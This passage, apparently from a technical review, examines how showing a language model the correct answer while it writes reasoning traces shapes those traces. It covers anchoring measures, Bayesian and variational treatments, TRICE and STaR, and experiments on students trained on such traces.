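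### Three measures of anchoring

Anchoring is the measurable dependence of a trace on the answer its writer saw. Peng and colleagues propose three measures of it. They took questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had Qwen3-Max write polished responses to serve as A, so A is usually a passage of text rather than a number or a click. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote the traces and supplied the probabilities for the measures.

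**Lexical anchoring** is the weighted share of the answer's words that turn up in the trace. It leaves out common function words and words that already appear in the question:

A_lex = Σ idf(w) · min(tf_R(w), tf_A(w)) / Σ idf(w) · tf_A(w)

Here tf_R(w) and tf_A(w) count how often the word w occurs in the trace and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rarer words more weight. Suppose the answer is "Scale the photo with the aspect ratio locked" and the question already contains "photo". Suppose also that the remaining words, "scale", "aspect", "ratio" and "locked", have weights of 2, 3, 3 and 4. A trace that contains only "scale" and "locked" of these scores (2 + 4) / 12 = 0.5. A writer can lower this score by avoiding the answer's words while still relying on the answer.

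**Trajectory anchoring** measures how much easier the trace becomes to predict, token by token, when the answer is visible. It uses entropy, H, which is high when many next tokens are about equally likely and zero when one is certain:

A_traj = average over positions t of [H(next token | Q, R before t) − H(next token | Q, A, R before t)]

For example, a trace might have two positions. At the first, a model without the answer assigns equal probability to four menu entries, which is an entropy of 2 bits. Given the answer, it assigns all the probability to one entry, so the entropy drops by 2 bits. At the second position, the next word is certain with or without the answer, so the drop is 0. The average drop is 1 bit. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured the drop at only five points in each trace, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

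**Probabilistic anchoring** measures how far the finished trace makes the answer predictable. Let ℓ be the average base-2 log-probability per token of the answer. Then

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q), with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1

Suppose a two-token answer has a probability of 1/256 given the question alone. Its base-2 log-probability is −8, or −4 per token. If the trace raises the probability to 1/64, the average rises to −3 per token. The score is (−3 + 4) / 4 = 0.25, so the trace has removed a quarter of the initial surprise.

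The table gives the average scores, multiplied by 100. "Ordinary" traces come from a prompt that shows the answer without telling the model to hide it or to follow a planned structure.

| Measure | Answer-blind traces | Ordinary answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical anchoring | 5.7 | about 15 |
| Trajectory anchoring | 2.3 | 31.5 |
| Probabilistic anchoring | 0.3 | 5.8 |

The traces clearly change on all three measures when the answer is shown. But even then, the traces removed only about 6% of the surprise in the answer, and 4.9% of them made the answer harder to predict.

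### Four zones

Peng and colleagues plot each trace by its trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, and divide the plot into four zones. They illustrate each zone with a reference text that they collected or constructed.

| Zone | Trajectory anchoring | Probabilistic anchoring | Reference text | Share of ordinary answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | Low | Low | An answer-blind trace | 38.0% |
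| Encode | Low | High | An answer-blind trace with a jumble of terms from the answer added at the end | 19.8% |
| Monitor | High | Low | The start of the answer, with most content words replaced by placeholders | 26.9% |
| Copy | High | High | The answer itself, used as the trace | 15.3% |

Repeating the analysis with Qwen3-8B gave almost the same shares, with 37.6% in the Reason zone.

The 62% figure depends on which prompting methods the paper compares, so it does not show that 62% of answer-conditioned traces are rationalised. The reference texts show what each corner of the plot means, but they do not fix the borders between zones. On each axis, zero is the average score of the answer-blind traces, and the border is the median of the four prompting methods' average scores. Ordinary prompting is one of those methods, so a large share of its traces will fall on each side of the border almost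 by construction. If all four methods came closer to answer-blind writing by the same proportion, the borders would move with them and the shares would stay about the same.

The raw threshold for probabilistic anchoring is 5.6, so a trace that removes 5% of the surprise in the answer counts as low and one that removes 6% counts as high. The paper also doesn't report how answer-blind traces are distributed across the zones, so we can't tell how many of them would fall outside "Reason".

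### What the measures miss

A good derivation also makes its answer predictable. The second trace for 10,403 ends with 101 × 103, which makes the answer 101 nearly certain. Its probabilistic anchoring would be close to 1, and it could land in the Encode zone even if its author had never seen the answer. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that valid reasoning has some predictive power. Answer-blind traces probably scored near zero in their data because an open-ended question has many acceptable responses, and a trace that leads to one of them does little to predict another model's exact wording. The measure is therefore much less suitable for problems with a single short answer.

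*Recon* even treats the same property as desirable, since it prefers the trace from which a model can best recover the action. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because a trace should lead to its answer, but through steps that a solver could have taken without knowing it. A score for the finished trace cannot distinguish a trace that derives the answer from one that leaks it.

Trajectory anchoring comes closer to this distinction because it follows the writing process, but it can miss cases where the answer changes the model's choice without changing the entropy. Suppose a model gives "Canvas" a probability of 90% and "Scale" 10% without the answer, and the reverse with it. The entropy is the same in both cases, so the measure shows no anchoring. Peng and colleagues also report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two sets of probabilities token by token and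 would detect the reversal.

Peng and colleagues adopted trajectory anchoring in place of an earlier measure based on how a trace's uncertainty rises and falls. They did so partly because the earlier measure had a rank correlation of 0.72 with trace length. For trajectory anchoring, the correlation is −0.07.

Another clue is how early the answer appears. In *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 mathematics problems and counted how many stated the final answer in the first fifth of the reasoning. When the prompt showed the answer and requested reasoning that arrived at it, 47.4% did. The share was 36.0% when the prompt showed the answer but included an instruction to derive it first, and 26.6% when the prompt left the answer out. So the wording of the request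 matters, as well as whether the model sees the answer.

This count does not penalise a trace for reaching its answer at the end. But more than a quarter of the answer-blind traces also stated the answer early, perhaps because the problem was easy or the model began with a good guess. An early answer is therefore only a warning sign, and it may not be a useful one for open-ended questions. In Peng and colleagues' data, ordinary answer-conditioned traces had provided only about a tenth of their eventual information about the answer a quarter of the way through, and about two-fifths by halfway.

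## The probability of a trace given the answer

Showing a model the answer changes what it writes, which is not a fault in itself. Someone who learns that a sum comes to 883 is right to prefer workings that end in 883. Bayes' rule determines how strong that preference should be, so we can compare a prompted model with an ideal writer.

### Reweighting traces by the answer

Let p(R | Q) be the probability that a model working without the answer writes the trace R, and let p(A | Q, R) be the probability that it then gives the answer A. Bayes' rule combines them:

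p(R | Q, A) = p(R | Q) · p(A | Q, R) / p(A | Q)

The denominator is the model's overall chance of reaching A, which is the same for every trace. The result, called the posterior, contains only traces that the model might have written unaided, and makes each one more or less probable depending on how likely it is to lead to A.

Suppose a model's unaided traces fall into four kinds. Sound traces derive A. Lucky traces reach A through a guess or errors that cancel out. Answer-led traces state A without giving a reason, like the one where the model called 101 "a natural candidate". The remaining traces don't reach A.

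| Kind of trace | Unaided model, p(R \| Q) | Ideal writer, p(R \| Q, A) | Prompted writer, q(R \| Q, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.05 | 0.4995 | 0.05 |
| Lucky | 0.05 | 0.4995 | 0.05 |
| Answer-led | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.90 |
| Misses A | 0.8999 | 0 | 0 |

These figures are hypothetical, and the last column is a severe case of rationalisation. The unaided model reaches A with probability 0.1001, so the ideal writer makes every successful trace about ten times as probable. That includes answer-led traces, but they remain rare because the unaided model hardly ever writes them.

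Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prove in *RAVR* that sampling traces from the posterior never lowers their average score, where a trace's score s = p(A | Q, R) is the probability that it leads to the answer A. If the average score is μ when traces are sampled without the answer, it is μ + Var(s)/μ under the posterior. Suppose one trace in ten leads to A with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1. The average without the answer is 0.18, and the posterior raises it to 0.5.

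The same account applies to reasoning about images. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) trains a model to write traces in proportion to their posterior probability while seeing only the image and the question.

### What a prompted model writes instead

The posterior from Bayes' rule uses the probabilities that the model assigns when it writes the reasoning before the answer. A model that sees the answer in its prompt samples from a different distribution, q(R | Q, A), because such a prompt elicits a different kind of text, probably closer to the explanations that follow answers in textbooks. Ordinary training doesn't make the two distributions agree, so Lin and colleagues' proof doesn't extend to q, although RAVR treats the prompted model as if it were the posterior.

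Their experiment suggests that q can contain useful traces. They took 50 hard questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed in all eight attempts without the answer, then gave it the answers and asked for the reasoning. GPT-5 judged more than half of the new traces to be coherent and free of any sign that the writer knew the answer. One question was which renewable source has the highest capacity factor, the share of its maximum output that a plant delivers. Without the answer, the model chose hydroelectric power and barely considered geothermal. Given the answer, it wrote that hydroelectric output varies with season and location, while a geothermal plant can run continuously.

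That argument uses facts a solver could have recalled unaided, but the judge assessed only the text. Comparing q with p(R | Q) is a stricter test.

### The variational lower bound

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(R) · ln [q(R) / p(R)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and large when q often produces traces that p rarely does. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

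The model's chance of reaching A is a sum over every trace it might write:

ln p(A | Q) = ln Σ p(R | Q) · p(A | Q, R)

Nobody can compute this sum over all possible texts. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(R | Q, A) turns it into an average over the traces that the answer-conditioned writer produces:

ln p(A | Q) = ln E_q [p(R | Q) · p(A | Q, R) / q(R | Q, A)]

The logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, a result known as Jensen's inequality. Moving the logarithm inside the average and separating the factors gives the variational lower bound:

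ln p(A | Q) ≥ E_q [ln p(A | Q, R)] − KL(q(R | Q, A) ‖ p(R | Q))

The expectation, or answer term, measures how reliably the writer's traces lead to A. The divergence measures how far they depart from what the model would write unaided. A rationalised trace scores well on the answer term because it ends in A, but it adds a lot to the divergence because it contains a step that a solver without A would hardly ever take.

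*Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning* (2026) applies the bound to the reasoning a robot does before it acts. It also gives the gap between the two sides as the divergence of q from the posterior, so the bound becomes an equality only when the writer samples exactly from the posterior.

### The cost in nats

In the table, both writers always reach A, so the answer term is zero for each. The prompted writer's divergence is

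0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.0001) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / 0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05 / 0.05) ≈ 8.2 nats

Nearly all successful traces are answer-led, and each is 9,000 times as probable as it would be without the answer. The ideal writer's divergence is ln(1 / 0.1001) ≈ 2.3 nats, the minimum for any writer that always reaches A on this question. The calculation assumes that, within each kind, the prompted writer produces traces in the same proportions as the unaided model; any other proportions would increase the divergence.

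The absolute divergence means little unless it is compared with the ideal writer's. If the unaided model reached A only once in 10,000 attempts, even the ideal writer would have a divergence of 9.2 nats. A brilliant and fully motivated step also adds a lot to the divergence if the model rarely produces it. The divergence therefore measures how unusual a trace is for a particular model, which is not quite the same as whether the trace gives reasons for its steps.

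### TRICE and STaR

In 2023, Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, sampled from the posterior by Markov-chain Monte Carlo. Methods of this family repeatedly propose a replacement for the current sample and accept or reject it by a rule that leads to the desired distribution. Their algorithm, TRICE, keeps one trace in memory for each question and updates it as follows:

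1. The current model writes a new trace without seeing A.
2. If the new trace ends in A, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the stored trace stays.
3. Training raises the probability of the stored traces that end in A.

In general, the rule accepts a proposal with probability min(1, p(A | Q, R_new) / p(A | Q, R_old)). When every trace either gives A or doesn't, the rule accepts those that do. A newly accepted trace is then an exact draw from the current model's posterior. For the question in the table, it takes about ten attempts on average to get an accepted trace. Harder questions take more attempts, so their stored traces are more likely to come from an outdated version of the model. The full version of TRICE also lowers the probability of failed attempts, and gives them more weight as the model becomes more accurate.

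Phan and colleagues compared TRICE with STaR, which reveals the answer after a failed attempt, and with rejection sampling, which also draws from the posterior. They used Google's PaLM 2-M and kept its weights fixed, training only a sequence of vectors placed before each question. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks.

| Training method | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
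|---|---|---|
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling with four traces | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

TRICE beat STaR on both benchmarks but lost to rejection sampling on GSM8K, so the results do not show that Markov chains are better than simpler ways of sampling the posterior. They also do not isolate the effect of showing the answer, because STaR trained many times on one fixed set of traces. Most BIG-Bench Hard tasks had only 150 training questions, and on 19 of the 27 tasks STaR eventually reproduced its own traces almost word for word.

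STaR also neglected difficult questions. It found no correct trace for about a fifth of the GSM8K training set, while TRICE missed about 1%. Phan and colleagues attribute part of this gap to STaR approximately maximising p(A | Q), whose gradient is p(A | Q) times the gradient of ln p(A | Q). A question that the model solves 1% of the time therefore has a hundredth of the influence it would have if training maximised ln p(A | Q), as TRICE does.

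TRICE still used some answer-conditioned traces. On BIG-Bench Hard, it initially filled its memory with traces generated from a prompt that stated the answer, and such a trace could stay there until a blind attempt succeeded. On GSM8K, Phan and colleagues started from blind traces because stating the answer had slowed learning and worsened the results.

### Correcting an answer-conditioned writer

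Blind proposals take a lot of compute on hard questions because most of them fail. A model given the answer succeeds more often, but its traces have to stay close to the posterior. Phan and colleagues tried to train such a model and found that it sometimes produced empty traces, since longer ones tended to receive lower weights. With careful tuning, it copied the blind model's reasoning and added the right answer at the end. In a problem about renovating a house, it calculated a loss of $10,000 and then gave the recorded answer, a profit of $70,000. In one training run, the divergence from the blind model averaged 0.61 nats before the final answer and 42.5 nats in the final answer.

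Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, try to prevent such shortcuts by changing what the writer learns from. Maximising the lower bound with respect to q trains the writer on its own samples, and they warn that the writer may then leak the answer into its trace. They instead minimise the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(p(R | Q, A) ‖ q). A blind model writes several traces for a question, and each is weighted by how often it leads to a correct answer. The writer then learns to produce the successful traces with the answer in its prompt. It can use the answer to select among ways of reasoning, but all its examples come from a model that did not see the answer.

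The trained writer will still differ from the posterior, so Zhou and colleagues correct its output with an importance weight:

w(R) = [p(R | Q) / q(R | Q, A)] · p(A | Q, R)

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, use the same kind of weight to choose among candidate thoughts behind passages of web text. They explain that the weight favours simple thoughts that make the passage predictable and penalises thoughts that are too obvious once the passage is known. If thoughts are chosen in proportion to their weights, their distribution approaches the posterior as the number of candidates grows.

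For the prompted writer in the table, sound and lucky traces each have a weight of 1, and answer-led traces each have a weight of 1/9,000. In a sample of 100 traces, the 90 answer-led ones would have a total weight of 0.01, and the other ten a total weight of 10. But reweighting cannot supply traces that the writer never produced. Zhou and colleagues draw eight traces per problem, and with a writer this poor there would be a 43% chance that all eight were answer-led.

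Long traces cause another difficulty because the ratio p(R | Q) / q(R | Q, A) multiplies thousands of token probabilities and varies enormously from trace to trace. Zhou and colleagues therefore replace it with its geometric mean per token, accepting some bias in return for stability. The corrected weight can still penalise traces whose whole style differs from the blind model's, but it could hide a single step that relies on the known answer. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, one unmotivated step that contributes a factor of 1/9,000 to the ratio would multiply the weight by 0.991, a reduction of less than 1%.

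Zhou and colleagues tested the method on about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems that already had long traces from other models. For each problem, they added the writer's highest-weighted trace to the original example. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks after training on this combined data, compared with 51.4% after training on the original examples alone. It averaged 48.2% when the added traces came from the blind model instead.

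This is good evidence that answer-conditioned traces can help a student when the model writing them has learned from traces written without the answer. It doesn't show how much seeing the answer contributed, because the answer-conditioned writer had trained for ten passes over the data and the model that didn't see the answer had trained for three.

Mixing the two kinds of trace may also help. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a small divergence keeps the writer away from traces the blind model would rarely produce, but doesn't make it cover all the approaches the blind model often uses. The model may get little practice with the approaches the writer misses, even though it has to rely on them when no answer is available. In the paper's experiments, drawing half the traces blind worked better than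 10% or 90%, and 10% worked better than 90%.

The evidence for the divergence term is less consistent. When Lin and colleagues removed it from RAVR, results on their mathematics data improved slightly. They suggest that seeing the answer did little to change the model's reasoning on those problems. RAVR also trained on blind attempts, and removing that part of the objective made results worse, especially in mathematics.

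### Lucky guesses in the posterior

Even perfect sampling from the posterior produces lucky guesses. In the table, sound and lucky traces have the same prior probability and both reach A, so the ideal writer produces them equally often. Half of its traces are unsound, though almost none are rationalised.

The lower bound is even higher for this mixture than for a writer that produces only sound traces. Such a writer would incur a penalty of ln(1 / 0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats instead of 2.3, because leaving out the lucky traces would move it further from the unaided model. The bound is higher when traces are likely and reach the answer, neither of which requires valid reasoning.

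Phan and colleagues print an example from a model trained with TRICE. In the problem, Bobbie's surname would be twice as long as Jamie Grey's if it lost two letters, and Samantha's is three letters shorter than Bobbie's. The trace counts five letters for Jamie and doubles that to get ten for Bobbie's surname. It should have doubled the four letters in "Grey" to get eight, then added the two removed letters. Both calculations give ten, so the trace still reaches the correct answer of seven letters for Samantha's surname.

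They found such cases to be much less common on GSM8K than on BIG-Bench Hard, where many questions are multiple choice, because guesses succeed more often when there are few options. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 5% of its attempts and otherwise guesses. With four options, a quarter of the guesses are right, and only 17% of the traces in the posterior are sound. If the answer is a number and only one guess in 100 is right, 84% are sound. A click on a menu with four plausible entries is closer to the multiple-choice case.

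## What students learn from answer-conditioned traces

Showing a model the answer changes the traces it writes, but that matters only if students trained on those traces do worse. The argument that they will overfit has four premises:

1. The trace depends on the answer its writer saw.
2. The student learns to write with the same dependence.
3. The student has no answer to depend on when it is in use.
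4. It therefore does worse than a student trained on blind traces, and the loss is largest on unfamiliar problems, where it can't guess the answer from similar training items.

Nobody disputes that the answer is missing in use. The other premises need evidence.

### Length and words of doubt

Kim and colleagues varied how much of a solution they put in the prompt to test how strongly this affects the reasoning trace. They chose 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, had solved in one to four of eight attempts. They then had the model answer the problems again with different kinds of help, and counted how many times each response used any of ten words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

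| Added to the question | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Words of doubt per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The final write-up of a solution, without the thinking before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| A response the model had written after seeing a full solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| A full solution, including its thinking | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Shorter responses contain fewer words of doubt, but the rate also fell, from about 14 per 1,000 tokens with no help to about 5 with the full solution. The model's predictions also became more certain, with average entropy per token dropping from 0.385 to 0.218. Asking for as much uncertainty as possible did little to reverse this. With the full solution still in the prompt, responses to that request averaged 3,098 tokens and 31 words of doubt.

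The second row of the table is closest to what most annotation pipelines do. The write-up contained both the answer and the method in about 640 tokens, yet the model still wrote almost as much as it did without help. Its style collapsed only when it had a complete train of thought to condense.

### Training on 800 responses of each kind

In the fine-tuning experiment mentioned earlier, Kim and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on two sets of 800 correct responses, one written without help and the other with the full solution in view. They tested both students on AIME, a demanding US school mathematics competition; the easier AMC; and MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems.

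| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| After unguided responses | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| After solution-guided responses | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Training on the unguided responses left the model's scores roughly unchanged. Training on the guided ones cut its scores on both AIME exams by almost two-thirds and its MATH-500 score by more than a quarter, although every response in the training set was correct.

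The effect is large, but the experiment doesn't show that the visible solution alone caused it. Guided responses averaged about 2,000 tokens and unguided ones about 12,000, so the student trained on guided responses had a sixth as much training text and was trained to end its search early. That could hurt its performance on hard problems regardless of what the responses contained. The guided responses were also written from a full solution with its thinking, which is far more than the final answer that most pipelines provide.

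In another test, Kim and colleagues used reinforcement learning on checkable answers but overrode the usual training signal wherever the model produced one of the ten words of doubt, so that training discouraged the word even in a successful attempt. Responses became shorter and scores fell, though by less than in their runs where a teacher with the solution scored the student's own attempts. Suppressing expressions of doubt can therefore cause some harm by itself, perhaps because a model that never writes "wait" has fewer occasions to go back. But because the responses also became shorter, the test doesn't fully separate the effect of removing doubt from the effect of reducing length.

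### The same comparison with a bare answer

Lee and colleagues came closer to ordinary practice by revealing only the final answer. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on its own blind traces for the 935 problems mentioned earlier, and another on the traces it wrote when asked to arrive at a stated answer. Every trace in both sets reached the correct answer. On MATH-500, the original model scored 95.2%, the blind student 95.1% and the answer-conditioned student 78.9%.

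Here the two sets differed much less in length, with the typical answer-conditioned trace about a quarter shorter. To test whether this mattered, Lee and colleagues cut each blind trace to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct answer, and trained a third student, which scored 95.0%. A modest difference in length therefore doesn't explain the loss, although the sixfold difference in Kim and colleagues' experiment could have contributed to the loss they found.

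Both groups also trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and tested it on MATH-500. The gap between the blind student and the other was 25 points when the writer was given full solutions and 7 points when it was given only final answers. The problems and training recipes differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that full solutions harm the student more.

The wording of the request made a large difference. With the answer still visible, an instruction to derive it first produced a student that scored 90.7%, and two more neutral instructions produced students that scored 93.7% and 94.3%. So most of the harm came from asking the model to reason towards the answer, and only about a point came from showing it the answer. Thought annotation for screen agents usually asks for the thinking behind a known click, which resembles the harmful request more than the neutral ones. However, Lee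 and colleagues trained students only on mathematics and code traces. In code, where the writer saw a reference program, the gap was 9.5 points on a benchmark of short Python tasks, even though every training example passed its tests.

The loss also varied widely, from 1.2 to 29.8 points across eight models that each trained on their own traces. It had a correlation of 0.96 with the increase in how often a model stated the answer early once it could see it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B hardly changed how it wrote traces when the answer was visible, and its two students differed by only 1.2 points. Eight models are a small sample, but the pattern matches the overfitting argument's prediction that students lose little when their training traces depend little on the answer.

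### Naming the answer early

If students imitate the dependence, it should appear in what they write when they aren't given an answer. On MATH-500, Lee and colleagues found that the answer-conditioned student stated its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the blind student and 38.7% for the original model. Part of the difference comes from length, because the answer-conditioned student wrote longer traces, so the first fifth covered more text. On problems that all three models solved, the gap was 9.4 points, but it shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points when Lee and colleagues counted early answers within a fixed number of characters. The student does seem to pick up the habit of stating its answer early, though less strongly than the first figures suggest.

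The longer traces are surprising because the student had trained on shorter ones, and an overconfident student should stop early. This student often kept writing without settling on anything. On 7.4% of problems it gave no usable answer within its limit of 32,768 tokens, compared with 0.4% for the blind student. Even on problems that both finished, it was 9.5 points less accurate. The damage may therefore differ from what Kim and colleagues describe, and the student may have learned to imitate reasoning written from a known answer without learning how to work one out.

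Two more experiments link the harm to stating the answer early. Lee and colleagues split the answer-conditioned traces into 438 that stated the answer in their first fifth and 497 that didn't, and trained a student on each group.

| Training traces | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer-conditioned, answer stated early | 64.2% |
| Answer-conditioned, answer stated later or never | 86.2% |
| Blind traces for the first set of problems | 94.0% |
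| Blind traces for the second set of problems | 94.8% |
| First set of answer-conditioned traces, with one line deleted | 88.8% |

For the last row, they deleted only the line where each trace first stated the answer, typically 1.4% of its text, and this recovered most of the lost accuracy. The rest of each trace did comparatively little harm, even though it also came from a model that knew the answer.

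An early answer isn't harmful in every trace, however. Nearly half of the blind traces for the same 438 problems also stated the answer early, and the student trained on them did well. This is probably because a blind writer has some reason for its early answer, such as a quick calculation or a guess that it then tests, whereas a writer given the answer could copy it from the prompt. The two traces for 10,403 differ in this way, and the harm comes from introducing 101 without a reason.

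### Hard problems and unfamiliar ones

The same two Qwen3-8B students took several other tests. MMLU and GPQA-Diamond are multiple-choice benchmarks of general knowledge and advanced science.

| Test | Blind student | Answer-conditioned student | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% | 4.9 |
| MATH-500, easiest level | 95.3% | 95.3% | 0.0 |
| MATH-500, hardest level | 89.8% | 70.9% | 18.9 |
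| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% | 27.2 |
| MMLU | 54.8% | 54.0% | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37.6% | 40.2% | −2.6 |

In mathematics, the loss generally grows with difficulty. A student can often work out the answer to an easy problem almost at once, so a habit of stating it early does little harm. A hard problem isn't necessarily unfamiliar, and unfamiliarity alone doesn't seem to cause a large loss. The two multiple-choice tests are further from the training data than any of the mathematics, but the loss on them was not large.

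Lee and colleagues explain its absence by saying that choosing an option requires little derivation. That is less convincing for GPQA-Diamond, whose questions are difficult. The untrained Qwen3-8B scored only 41.9% on GPQA-Diamond in their tests, but 58.1% in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, where answer-conditioned training did lower the score. The tests by Lee and colleagues may therefore have prompted little reasoning from any of the models.

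For that test, Peng and colleagues had a large model write traces for 100,000 chatbot requests and answers like those in their anchoring measurements. They compared five ways of writing the traces, and the model had access to the answer in all five. They then tested the students on science and competition mathematics.

| Student and test | Before training | After ordinary answer-conditioned traces | Range across all five methods |
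|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 to 44.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 73.3 | 56.7 | 49.2 to 59.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GPQA-Diamond | 58.1 | 49.5 | 49.5 to 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA-Diamond | 64.1 | 60.6 | 60.1 to 65.2 |

Qwen3-8B lost 36.7 points on AIME, more than half of its score. We can't tell how much of this fall comes from the visible answer, because Peng and colleagues didn't test a student trained on blind traces for the same requests. The argument predicts a collapse on unfamiliar problems, but fine-tuning on so many general requests might have weakened the model's competition mathematics even with blind traces. Every trained variant fell on AIME, and Peng and colleagues point out that their training data contained no mathematics of comparable difficulty.

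The differences between the five methods are more informative because all five used the same requests and answers. On AIME, the best 8-billion-parameter student scored 10.9 points above the worst, or about three of the 30 problems. How the traces were written therefore seems to matter. However, the best method also used a specially trained writer and gave the traces an explicit structure, and either may have helped for reasons unrelated to the answer.

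Peng and colleagues did include blind traces in a smaller experiment with 16,000 examples. They tested the students on ArenaHard, a benchmark of open-ended requests much like the training data. Students trained on blind traces scored 45.2, and those trained on ordinary answer-conditioned traces scored 44.0. With a different teacher and judge, the scores were 37.8 and 35.4. If the overfitting argument is right, losses on familiar requests should be small, as they were here, but the experiment has no matching test on unfamiliar requests.

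The evidence for the last premise is therefore uneven. Answer-conditioned traces clearly hurt students on hard mathematics, but it is still uncertain whether unfamiliarity adds to the harm separately from difficulty.

### Using the answer only after a failure

STaR and several later pipelines reveal the answer only after a blind attempt fails, so their training sets mix blind and answer-conditioned traces. Lee and colleagues copied this design with Qwen3-8B. Adding the answer-conditioned traces, which made up 45.8% of the combined set, reduced MATH-500 accuracy from 95.2% to 91.2%. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they made up 27.6% of the set, and accuracy dropped from 92.2% to 90.7%. However, students trained only on blind traces already scored above 90% on this benchmark, which left little room for hard new problems to help.

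Goncharov, Vyazhev and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing*, compared five ways of preparing traces for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with up to ten options per question. DeepSeek V4 models wrote the traces, and three students with 3 to 4 billion parameters trained on them. The sets contained:

- every blind trace, whether its answer was right or wrong;
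- only the blind traces with right answers;
- an explanation of the given answer for every question;
- the correct blind traces, with explanations replacing the wrong ones;
- the correct blind traces, with the wrong ones continued until they reached the right answer.

Training the students only on explanations of a given answer made them worse, even though the prompt for these explanations asked for natural uncertainty, several options and self-correction, as if the writer were solving the question from scratch. Asking for the appearance of a search was also not enough in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

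Using the answer only on failed questions gave better results. In the last method, the teacher received its own failed attempt, the wrong option it had chosen and the right one, and continued as though it had noticed a mistake. In an example from Goncharov and colleagues, the teacher has to find the perimeter of a 3 by 2 rectangle. It first multiplies the sides and gets 6, then writes that this is the area and adds all four sides to get 10.

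The measured benefit of correction is very small. Students trained on corrected traces averaged 52.5% when they could reason for up to 4,096 tokens, compared with 51.6% for students trained on all the blind traces. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the averages were 52.7% and 52.8%, respectively. Each figure comes from one run per student, and at the higher limit one of the three students did slightly worse with corrections. Goncharov and colleagues also cut traces off at 8,192 characters, which shortened about a fifth of them and would have removed the correction from some.

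Correction is reasonable, since the teacher writes most of each trace without seeing the answer and the student sees a wrong path abandoned. But the teacher looks for a mistake because the prompt reveals that there is one. In use, the student has to recognise without such a hint when its reasoning has gone wrong.

*HEAL* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from repairing failures with the known answer. It fixes part of a failed attempt, filters out suspected shortcuts, and trains the student on the examples in a planned order. This method beat stronger versions of rejection sampling across three students and five benchmarks, though the filter and the ordering may account for some of the improvement. The paper also acknowledges that plausible but invalid rationalisations can survive the filter. Even so, the result is evidence that a pipeline can use a known answer well when it limits how much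 of the trace the answer shapes and checks the finished trace.

### A short style that persists

Reinforcement learning often follows fine-tuning and might undo bad habits by rewarding only correct answers. Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *M3OPD-Reasoner*, for questions about images and video. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 1.35 million traces written by models that had seen the correct answer, then applied reinforcement learning. Qwen3.5-9B itself wrote the traces for the image questions, and a stronger model wrote those for video. The paper's "self-checks" are phrases with which a model verifies a result, revises a step or considers an alternative.

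| Image questions in mathematics, science and logic | Accuracy | Characters of reasoning | Self-checks per 1,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0% | 23,400 | 3.09 |
| After fine-tuning | 63.4% | 3,500 | 1.69 |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 73.8% | 4,800 | 1.98 |

Fine-tuning made the reasoning much shorter and reduced the density of self-checks, and reinforcement learning restored only a little of either. A specialist model trained directly with reinforcement learning on these questions produced 11,300 characters, with 2.57 self-checks per 1,000. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly keeps the style it starts from. The pattern was weaker for questions about charts, documents and counting, where self-checks returned almost to their original density but responses stayed short.

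The style persisted through reinforcement learning much more than the loss of accuracy did. Afterwards, the model scored above the original and only about a point below the 74.9% of a model given the same reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning.

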